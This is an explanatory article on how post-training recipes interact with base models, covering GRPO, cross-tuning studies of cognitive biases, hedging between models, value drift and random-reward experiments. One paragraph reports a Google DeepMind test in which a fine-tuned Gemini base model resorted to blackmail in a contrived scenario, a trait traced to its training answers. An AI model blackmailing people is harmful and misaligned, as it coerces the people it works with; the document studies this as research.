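# Crossing base models with post-training recipes: what the comparisons show about pretraining

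## What is learned by applying the same post-training to different base models?

During pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of building a large language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests and, in many recent models, reason at length before answering. In the finished assistant, it is hard to tell which stage produced a particular trait, such as skill at algebra or a habit of refusing harmless requests. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers give several base models the same post-training, or give one base model several kinds of post-training, and look at where the results differ.

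### The stages of training

Pretraining uses most of the training data. Olmo 3, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data along with the model, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Many developers then add mid-training, a late stage on a smaller, selected mix with more mathematics, code and instruction-style text. For Olmo 3 this mix came to 100 billion tokens, and a further 50 billion (in the 7-billion-parameter model) were used to teach the model to handle long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) and *OctoThinker* (2025) both note that "mid-training" has no settled definition. Here it counts as the last part of pretraining, and "base model" means the model after both. A modern base model may therefore already have been trained on a good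 deal of assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included instruction data and worked reasoning in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses written by people or stronger models. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the text is different. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used about 939,000 prompts for this stage in *Tülu 3*, an open post-training project at the same institute.

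Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them before this stage. The method takes little compute because the model doesn't need to generate responses during training.

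In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. Only correct answers earn a reward. The term RLVR specifies only where the reward comes from, so a developer still has to choose a learning algorithm. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the term, used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Most later studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

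GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and compares every score with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $A_i$, the "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes that answer up or down. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes the general point that learning stalls when the sampled answers are too alike. The most obvious way a base model can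 limit a recipe, then, is by never producing a correct answer to a question in sampling. When the samples include both right and wrong answers, GRPO can have a very large effect. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) ran GRPO on DeepSeek-V3-Base with no SFT beforehand, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's responses, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek used it to train students from four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained the Qwen students on roughly 800,000 samples from the teacher.

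### Why a recipe is a bundle

Each of these methods leaves so much open that "we applied DPO" hardly specifies what was done to the model. A post-training recipe is the whole procedure: the data, the algorithm, the settings (learning rate, number of passes over the data, strength of penalties) and the output format, including the chat template (the fixed markers around the user's and the assistant's turns).

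Lambert and colleagues varied many of these parts separately. When they took the mathematics data out of their SFT mix, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Changing the chat template moved the average over their test suite between 51.6 and 53.0. They also ran one variant of DPO with different settings, starting each time from the same SFT model, which averaged 55.7, and using the same preference pairs. The resulting averages ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the learning rate, a penalty coefficient and the number of passes. If one base model were trained with the worst of these settings and another with the best, the settings alone could produce a gap of about ten points.

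### The table

The natural way to lay out these experiments is a table with base models as rows and recipes as columns. Each cell holds one base model trained with one recipe, and one column holds the same models with no post-training at all. Statisticians call an experiment that fills every cell a factorial design. The scores in this one are invented:

| | No post-training | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
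|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Base B | 50 | 55 | 65 |

The *endpoint* is the score after the recipe, which is 70 for base A under recipe 1. The *gain* is the endpoint minus the starting score in the first column. Recipe 1 adds 30 points to base A and 5 to base B, and recipe 2 adds 15 to each.

A *main effect* is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the other. Recipe 1 has an average endpoint of 62.5 and recipe 2 of 60, so the main effect is 2.5 points in favour of recipe 1. This average is correct but describes neither model, because recipe 1 beats recipe 2 by 15 points on base A and loses to it by 10 on base B. The *interaction* is how much the effect of the recipe differs between the base models, here 15 − (−10) = 25 points, ten times the main effect.

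The same 25 comes out whether one works with gains or endpoints. For base A, the gain from recipe 1 minus the gain from recipe 2 is

$$(70 - 40) - (55 - 40) = 70 - 55 = 15$$

and the starting score of 40 drops out. For base B the 50 drops out in the same way and leaves −10. So long as the comparison is between two recipes on the same base model, nobody needs to know where that model started. This is convenient, because the starting score of a base model is an awkward thing to measure. The model has had no training in the answer format that the test expects, and its score can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues mention, among the troubles of earlier reinforcement learning studies, improvements from a corrected prompt template that outweighed the improvements from the training itself.

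Comparing one recipe across two base models offers no such relief. Under recipe 1, the endpoints differ by 15 points and the gains by 25, because the 10 points by which base B started ahead remain in the sum:

$$(70 - 55) - (40 - 50) = 15 + 10 = 25$$

Under recipe 2, base B finishes 10 points ahead although both models gained exactly 15. A reader who saw only the endpoints would conclude that base B responds better to recipe 2, when all of its lead was there at the start. (That 25 turns up again is a result of the chosen numbers. Recipe 2 adds the same amount to both models, so all the unevenness lies with recipe 1.)

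### One row, one column

Many published experiments fill only part of the table, such as a single row. For example, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base, three stages of a model that writes out its reasoning, three stages of a model that answers directly, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. Since they all descend from the same base, differences among them come from post-training. A single row can show at which stage a trait appears or which recipe helps this base model most, but not whether the recipes would rank the same way on another base model. In the invented table, a researcher with only the first row would recommend recipe 1, and a colleague with only the second would recommend recipe 2.

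A row also gives only weak evidence about what the base model contributed, since the base never changes. Looking inside the base model can help. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studies a model's tendency to answer from the text it is given when that text conflicts with what it has memorised. Several recipes applied to one model gave sharply different results: five GRPO variants produced small gains, but when a round of supervised training came first, the same GRPO recipe added essentially nothing (0.001, p = 0.91). The paper also identifies an internal direction that governs this tendency in the starting model, before any training, and reports that suppressing it reduces the later gains from SFT on conflicting examples and from DPO. This intervention provides evidence about the starting model that the row of scores would not have provided.

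Lambert and colleagues trained four base models on their full SFT mix and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 scored 76.2 and 31.5 at 8 billion parameters, and 91.1 and 53.7 at 70 billion. Qwen 2.5 at 7 billion scored 79.2 and 49.4, and the version with extra mathematical pretraining scored 86.3 and 56.4. They conclude that model size and pretraining data both matter for later skills. The final scores support this well, but there are no scores from before the SFT, so we can't tell whether the mathematical Qwen learned more from the shared data or began seven points ahead. The recipe also differed slightly between models. The two Llama scores are from the finished Tülu 3 SFT models, which were trained with learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶ at the smaller size and 2×10⁻⁶ at the larger.

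Adding the missing first column would help, but gains are also limited by a test's maximum score. When the same project applied RLVR after DPO, the smaller Llama model went from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, while the larger stayed at 93.5. Lambert and colleagues attribute the larger model's lack of progress to its score already being near the ceiling. If they are right, the two base models gained different amounts partly because of the test's limit, so the difference is weak evidence about how either responds to reinforcement learning.

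### The inference

All these comparisons rely on the inference that if the same recipe produces different results on different base models, the difference comes from the base models. This is close to a truism, except that chance can also produce a difference, since the random seed alone can shift a score. The inference is appealing because it would turn a cheap experiment on finished models into evidence about pretraining, which is expensive to repeat and often secret. In the most striking cases, some base models improve when a program assigns rewards at random, and others do not.

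When one base model responds better than another to the same recipe, the comparison alone doesn't show why, because the two usually differ in many respects at once, including size, architecture, pretraining corpus and mid-training. A base model may respond well because it has a skill that the recipe brings out, because it already writes in the format that the checker accepts, or because its training data contained the test problems. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose pretraining and mid-training data are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot rule out that the models had seen the test problems. For the Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, they filtered the reinforcement learning data to remove overlap with the pretraining and mid-training data, so that leakage between the stages would not confound the results.

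Ideally, the rows would differ in only one respect. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) comes near this by varying the share of hard examples in the pretraining corpus. Reward improved markedly during post-training for models with 20–50% hard examples, but little for models with none or only hard examples, and this difference can be attributed to the corpus. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a similar design for SFT, with two base models of the same architecture that differ in the order of their pretraining data and in how the developers assembled the final checkpoint. It also explains that such designs are rare because released models often come without the full data and procedure needed to rerun their pretraining, and small models trained from scratch may be too weak to give stable results afterwards. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by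 Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) judged it too expensive to pretrain one model on several corpora, so they swapped the tuning data between two existing base models, which they call cross-tuning.

With existing models, even a clear difference in how they respond to post-training can be hard to attribute to either pretraining or earlier post-training. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied eighteen post-training runs on two starting models and up to 1,532 competition problems, and asked which of the rarely solved problems each run improved. Runs from the same starting model largely agreed, with a ceiling on predictability of about 0.9, but the correlation between the two starting models was only 0.25. Duan concludes that the pattern of improvement depends on the base model, not on the problems. However, one starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had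 already been post-trained by distillation on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek's teacher model, while the other, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had not. The low agreement between them may owe as much to that distillation as to anything in pretraining.

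## Do fine-tuned models resemble those with the same base or those with the same tuning data?

Tuning two base models on each of two datasets produces four fine-tuned models. Each shares its base with one of the others and its tuning data with another, so we can compare which of the two it behaves more like. Itzhak and colleagues used this design to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. For example, a person who prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate" shows the framing effect, and language models often do the same. Earlier work from the same group had found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, so the tuning data was an obvious possible cause.

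### The cross-tuning experiment

The base models were OLMo-7B, an ancestor of Olmo 3, and T5-11B, an older model from Google. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of instruction data made up of dialogues between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues chose this pair because tuning had pushed some biases in opposite directions. On a test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by how believable it is, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. To find out whether the base models or the data explained this contrast, the researchers tuned each base model on both data sets, with three seeds for each of the four combinations.

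They scored every model on 32 biases. Thirty come from a benchmark that casts the model as a manager with a decision to make, with 1,000 test cases per bias. Each case pairs a neutral control prompt with a treatment prompt that contains the bias-inducing element. In a test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, the control prompt asks what share of some testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. The treatment prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. In simplified form the score is

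$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to the control prompt, $a_2$ is the answer to the treatment prompt, and $k$ is either 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. A model that allocates 50% without the anchor and 70% with it would score 20/70, or about 0.29. If the anchor makes no difference, the score is zero. (For the other two biases, the score is the difference in how often the model picks a target option under treatment and under control.)

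A model's 32 average scores make up its *bias vector*, which can be treated as a position in a space with 32 dimensions. There is also a finer version with one score for each of the 200 scenarios behind each benchmark bias, or 6,000 numbers in all. If the tuning data determines the biases, models with the same data should lie close together in this space. If the base model determines them, models with the same base should. The silhouette score measures how well a given grouping fits. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the other models in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

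$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average of $s$ over all models approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and stays near 0 when the grouping is arbitrary.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104* | 0.066* |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034* |
| K-means | 0.104* | 0.052* |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

K-means sorts the models into two groups using only their scores. An asterisk means that the silhouette was higher than at least 95% of the silhouettes from shuffled labels. Grouping by base did better than grouping by data at both levels, and on the 6,000 scenario scores K-means separated the models by base with only two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes minor adjustments.

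Even the winning score is low, though. Across the 32 biases, two models with different bases lie on average 12% further apart than two with the same base (1.327 against 1.183). The corresponding figure for tuning data is 4%. On the scenario scores the grouping by data passes the significance test too, so the data left a detectable mark. Some individual biases follow the base and others follow the data, as these averages over three seeds show:

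| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect and belief bias barely change when the tuning data changes. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is positive for both models tuned on Tulu-2 and slightly negative for both tuned on Flan. Negativity bias also seems to depend on the tuning data, but the three OLMo runs on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10, so the pattern could easily be chance.

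### How much the experiment can support

The split by base may not come from the pretraining corpora, since OLMo and T5 differ in much else. T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion. It uses one network to read the input and another to write the output, and it learned mostly by filling gaps in text, while OLMo is a single network that learned by predicting the next token. The fine-tuning settings differed as well, because Itzhak and colleagues kept those of each base model's original tuning. OLMo went through about 5,500 steps of 128 examples and T5 about 16,000 steps of 64, so models with the same base also shared part of a recipe. Running three seeds doesn't separate these differences from the effect of the corpora, because all three runs start from the same base model.

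The tuning itself is a more awkward problem. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both changes could plausibly keep a model closer to its base than full tuning would, which would favour the conclusion they reached. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, the retuned models recovered at least 85% of the improvement seen in the developers' own versions. Their biases matched those of the developers' versions much less closely. Average bias scores over the three seeds correlated with the originals at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the retuned models account for about a quarter and a third of the variation in the originals' scores, respectively.

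In the table above, the framing effect appears to depend on the base model, with scores of about 0.5 for OLMo and 0.1 for T5. That gap is absent from the developers' own models, which the experiment was meant to explain. There, OLMo scored 0.35 and T5 scored 0.44. Belief bias is more consistent. OLMo and T5 have opposite signs in both sets of models, although T5's score fell from 0.50 in Google's tuned model to 0.10 in the retuned version.

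To test models tuned without LoRA, Itzhak and colleagues also examined six fully tuned models that other groups had released. Three started from Llama 2 and three from Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, and each was tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. On the scenario scores, the silhouette was again higher by base (0.096) than by data (0.014), which is encouraging because the worry about LoRA doesn't apply here. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so about one shuffle in ten reproduces the split by base exactly, and the result could hardly have passed a 95% test however strong it was. The split by base also matches a split by who did the tuning, since a single group, listed as DICE, made all three Mistral models, while the Llama models came from the Allen Institute for AI and the Vicuna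 project.

### Hedging in conversations between models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They were interested in the panels of models that developers sometimes assemble to debate a question or judge an answer. A common piece of advice is to take one model from each family to get different perspectives. Family here means the brand name (Qwen, Llama, Gemma or DeepSeek), so it covers both the base model and whatever its developer did afterwards.

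Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 posts from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write the threads. One model replied to each post and another replied to that reply. Eleven models produced 940,000 of these exchanges. A program searched the last paragraph of each reply for set phrases that signal a challenge, a correction or a hedge. The 18 hedging phrases include "perhaps" and "I think". The researchers compared the program's labels with those of a language model acting as judge, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for hedging on the comparison between families. It stayed below 0.05 for challenges and corrections, and the researchers rest their main claim on hedging alone.

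They compared models along four axes:

- **Size:** Llama with 8 billion parameters against Llama with 3 billion.
- **Runtime:** one set of Qwen3 weights with its thinking mode on or off.
- **Recipe:** different post-training within one family.
- **Family:** one instruction-tuned model of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters from each of the four families.

The largest hedging difference was 10.4 percentage points between recipes within a family and 7.5 points between families, a ratio of 1.4. However, the recipe comparisons include one between DeepSeek's own chat model and its distillation of Llama. Those models share a developer but have different base models, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of the recipe.

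A second experiment avoids this problem by using four models that all started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base: Meta's own instruction-tuned version, Tülu 3 after DPO, Tülu 3 after RLVR, and DeepSeek's reasoning distillation. The researchers paired each model with itself and with each of the others, for 1.6 million exchanges. Averaged over partners, Meta's version hedged in 37.6% of its replies, the two Tülu versions in about 24%, and the distilled model in 22.2%. Models with the same base but different post-training can therefore differ by about 15 percentage points in how often they hedge.

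Zhang and colleagues lead with a comparison that keeps the responding model fixed and changes its partner. The distilled model hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model, a gap of 18.22 points. This shows that a partner's post-training can alter how a model replies, which matters for anyone building a panel, but it provides little evidence about whether models with the same base resemble each other.

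I would also discount the size of that gap somewhat, because agreement with the judge on these Llama conversations was only 0.38.

Zhang and colleagues concede that errors in the phrase detector would inflate the contrast if they varied with the recipe, for instance if the distilled model often wrote "perhaps" without softening any claim. The pattern also did not reappear on a second base. DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen 2.5 hedged in 19% to 20% of its replies whichever partner it had, although the detector was even weaker on those conversations (kappa of 0.14). The four Llama models all share one base, so they give almost no evidence about how much the base matters.

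### Where expressed values come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied at which stage of post-training a model acquires the opinions it expresses. They gave two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3 the same two rounds of SFT, one on WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and one on Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and a model's "value" on a topic was the average probability of each stance across its answers.

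Fine-tuning quickly moved the models' answers towards the positions most common in the tuning data. On immigration, tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. In the data sets themselves, 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral, many of them refusals, and 67% of the Alpaca examples are supportive. Qwen models showed the same pattern, so on this measure models tuned on the same data give similar answers even when their bases differ.

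Preference training on two standard data sets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, though in one case support for climate action rose by 0.27. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same position and differ in style. To test this, they wrote pairs of responses that took opposite sides. With these pairs, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model, raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not change it.

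Bhatia and colleagues set pretraining aside, but their published figures allow a comparison between bases. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, after SFT on WildChat, DPO that favoured supporting answers raised support by an average of 0.42 over the 11 topics in Llama and 0.44 in Qwen. DPO that favoured opposing answers raised opposition by 0.49 in Llama but only 0.23 in Qwen, and Llama moved further on every topic. This is an interaction between base and recipe, since the base made a large difference in one direction and little in the other. The comparison is limited because the models differ in size (3 and 4 billion parameters). The matching tables for Alpaca also list identical changes for the two bases, which looks like a copying error.

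For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of two Gemini models on only the Gemini SFT data. The resulting models closely matched the production models on most safety tests, which rules out later reinforcement learning as the main source of Gemini's safety properties. The experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, because both models went through both stages, and the researchers warn against extending the finding to other model families.

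### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the behaviour studied. Tuning data contains thousands of direct examples of hedging, refusing to take sides and agreeing with the user. It rarely contains pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant number, so a model's susceptibility to anchoring must come from elsewhere. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists a similar hypothesis, that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where the SFT data leaves a behaviour underspecified.

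In its own experiment, Google DeepMind found that different traits in a single model came from different sources. It tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. Doubt that the year was really 2026 and blackmail in a contrived test scenario both depended on the answers. They persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and largely disappeared with the answers from Olmo's own data. A third trait, distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. It also remained clearly higher in the Gemini base than in the Olmo base after both had trained on Olmo data, which points to pretraining. Google DeepMind suspects that Olmo abstains from blackmail partly because it fails to notice the opportunity, which weakens the blackmail result.

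The answer also depends on how different the recipes are. Zhang and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the models in a three-model panel differed in their rates of challenging, correcting and hedging. A panel from three families scored 0.034. A panel of three Llama models with different recipes scored 0.251, but only because it included the reasoning distillation. When Tülu 3 after RLVR replaced that model, the score fell to 0.005. This is unsurprising, since the panel then included two Tülu models from successive stages of one project, but replacing one model was enough to change whether recipe or family appeared to matter more. Two of the three measures behind these scores also failed the check against the judge.

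There is less evidence that the distance between base models has the same effect, though one would expect it to. OLMo and T5 are about as far apart as two base models get, and the four families in the conversation study are much closer. Llama 2 and Mistral resemble each other far more than OLMo and T5 do, yet their silhouette by base was higher (0.096 against 0.066 on the same 6,000 scenario scores). That may be because a single group made all the Mistral models, or because there were few models. None of these studies varied the distance between bases on purpose.

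## Why do random rewards improve some base models and not others?

The tuning data in the experiments above contained examples of the behaviour under study, such as hedged replies or supportive answers about immigration, so a model could have learned the behaviour from the data. Random rewards remove that possibility. The model writes its own answers to mathematics problems and a program scores them at random, so if accuracy rises, the rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this training raised one model's accuracy by more than 20 points, while other models gained little or got worse.

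### One recipe with five rewards

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba pretrained with extra mathematics. The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions. The runs lasted 300 steps and differed only in the rule that decided whether an answer received a reward of 1 or 0.

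| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers the model wrote before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed final answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

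MATH-500 is a standard set of 500 problems from MATH. The model scored 49.4% on it before training, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue is too low. The order of the last two rows depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model trained for format had reached 71.4%, while the one trained with random rewards had reached only 65.0%. That 15.6-point gain from random rewards is close to the 15.8 points reported in the first announcement of the result, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. In the second half of training, the random-reward model kept improving and the format-reward model's score dropped.

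The probability of a reward hardly mattered as long as it was above zero. Random rewards with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, a group of 16 answers contains a rewarded one for only about one question in 63, so the algorithm could learn from roughly one question per step. At a probability of zero, the model did not change, as expected.

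Gains were smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards were clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Qwen may have memorised some of the older test problems, as *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) argues.

Shao and colleagues then gave eight more models the same training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, improved clearly under every reward except the random one, which worked less reliably, especially in smaller models. Two versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, improved substantially only with correct rewards. The four Llama models mostly gained little or lost accuracy when the reward was uninformative. Three of the eight models had already had some post-training,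 so they are not base models in the sense used here, but models in the same family mostly behaved alike.

### Answers written as code

Looking for something that set the Qwen-Math models apart, the researchers noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its answers before any reinforcement learning, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the output "10.816653826391969" itself, and correctly concluded that the distance is 3√13. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and its answers without code 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

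Under most of the rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Under correct rewards it also rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this switch could contribute. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy and only the mix had changed, from 65.0% code to 95.6%, the overall score would have risen to

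$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5$$

That is a gain of 10 points, about half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced. Shao and colleagues made a similar estimate by tracking individual problems. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems that the model first answered in words and later in code.

To test whether code caused the improvement, they skipped training and forced each model to begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

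| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | none | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

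Adding one sentence at the start of the answer raised the two Qwen-Math models' scores by 15 to 24 points. The same sentence made the Llama model much worse and also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote code in nearly all its answers but did better when it didn't. Training with informative rewards made Qwen2.5-7B write less code, and 93.9% of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to words. Reinforcing a model's usual way of answering therefore helps only if that way works well.

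Code explains only part of the improvement. In another set of runs, an answer earned a reward only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. Under this rule, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward still improved it as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on harder tests. The researchers suspect that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition.

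### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so it penalises some answers while rewarding others. When rewards are random, if 60% of the rewarded answers are right, about 60% of the penalised ones are too, and on average the two effects cancel. The improvement therefore can't be explained by most of the model's answers being right. Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in clipping, a safeguard in the algorithm.

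After the model has written a batch of answers, GRPO usually makes several updates with them before it asks for new ones. In this experiment each batch had 1,024 answers and each update used 128, which makes eight updates. From the second update on, the model being trained is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. For each token $y_t$, the algorithm tracks the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

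where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote the answer and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability it gives the token now. Training then maximises, summed over tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $A$ is the answer's advantage, and the clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as in this experiment, a rewarded answer stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and a penalised answer stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping is meant to prevent the model from changing too much in response to one batch.

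Under random rewards the advantage is zero on average, whatever the answer. While a token's ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2, rewarded answers no longer push the probability up but penalised answers still push it down. Below 0.8, only the upward pushes remain. The average push on a token is therefore proportional to

$$
\begin{cases}
+\nabla\rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t < 0.8 \\
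0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho_t \le 1.2 \\
-\nabla\rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t > 1.2
\end{cases}
$$

where $\nabla\rho_t$ is the direction of change that makes the token more likely.

The pull back towards the old model affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 can rise freely, because the downward pull would start only at 1.02, which is impossible. The algorithm resists only large falls in its probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 meets resistance as soon as it leaves the narrow range from 0.016 to 0.024. The researchers conjecture that, over many batches, this asymmetry concentrates the model on what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

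Shao and colleagues' experiments partly support the conjecture. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens and the share of code both rose during random-reward training. They switched clipping off in three ways, for example by making only one update per batch so that the ratio is always 1. Without clipping, code did not become more common and accuracy did not reliably improve over 650 steps. But these runs were erratic, and with some seeds the model improved a great deal. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of February 2026 they present clipping as the explanation.

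### Clipping or the strength of the starting model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same training questions, learning rate, group size and clipping threshold, and reached the opposite conclusion about clipping. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some of their runs with clipping got worse. When they tightened the threshold to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting, some runs failed and the successful ones all ended near 70%. Shao and colleagues' model also ended near 70%, after gaining 21.4 points from a starting score of 49.4%, so the two groups seem to have produced the same effect.

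Chen and colleagues argue that clipping is too weak to cause the improvement from random rewards. In this model, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They also derive that, with the experiment's settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least about 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

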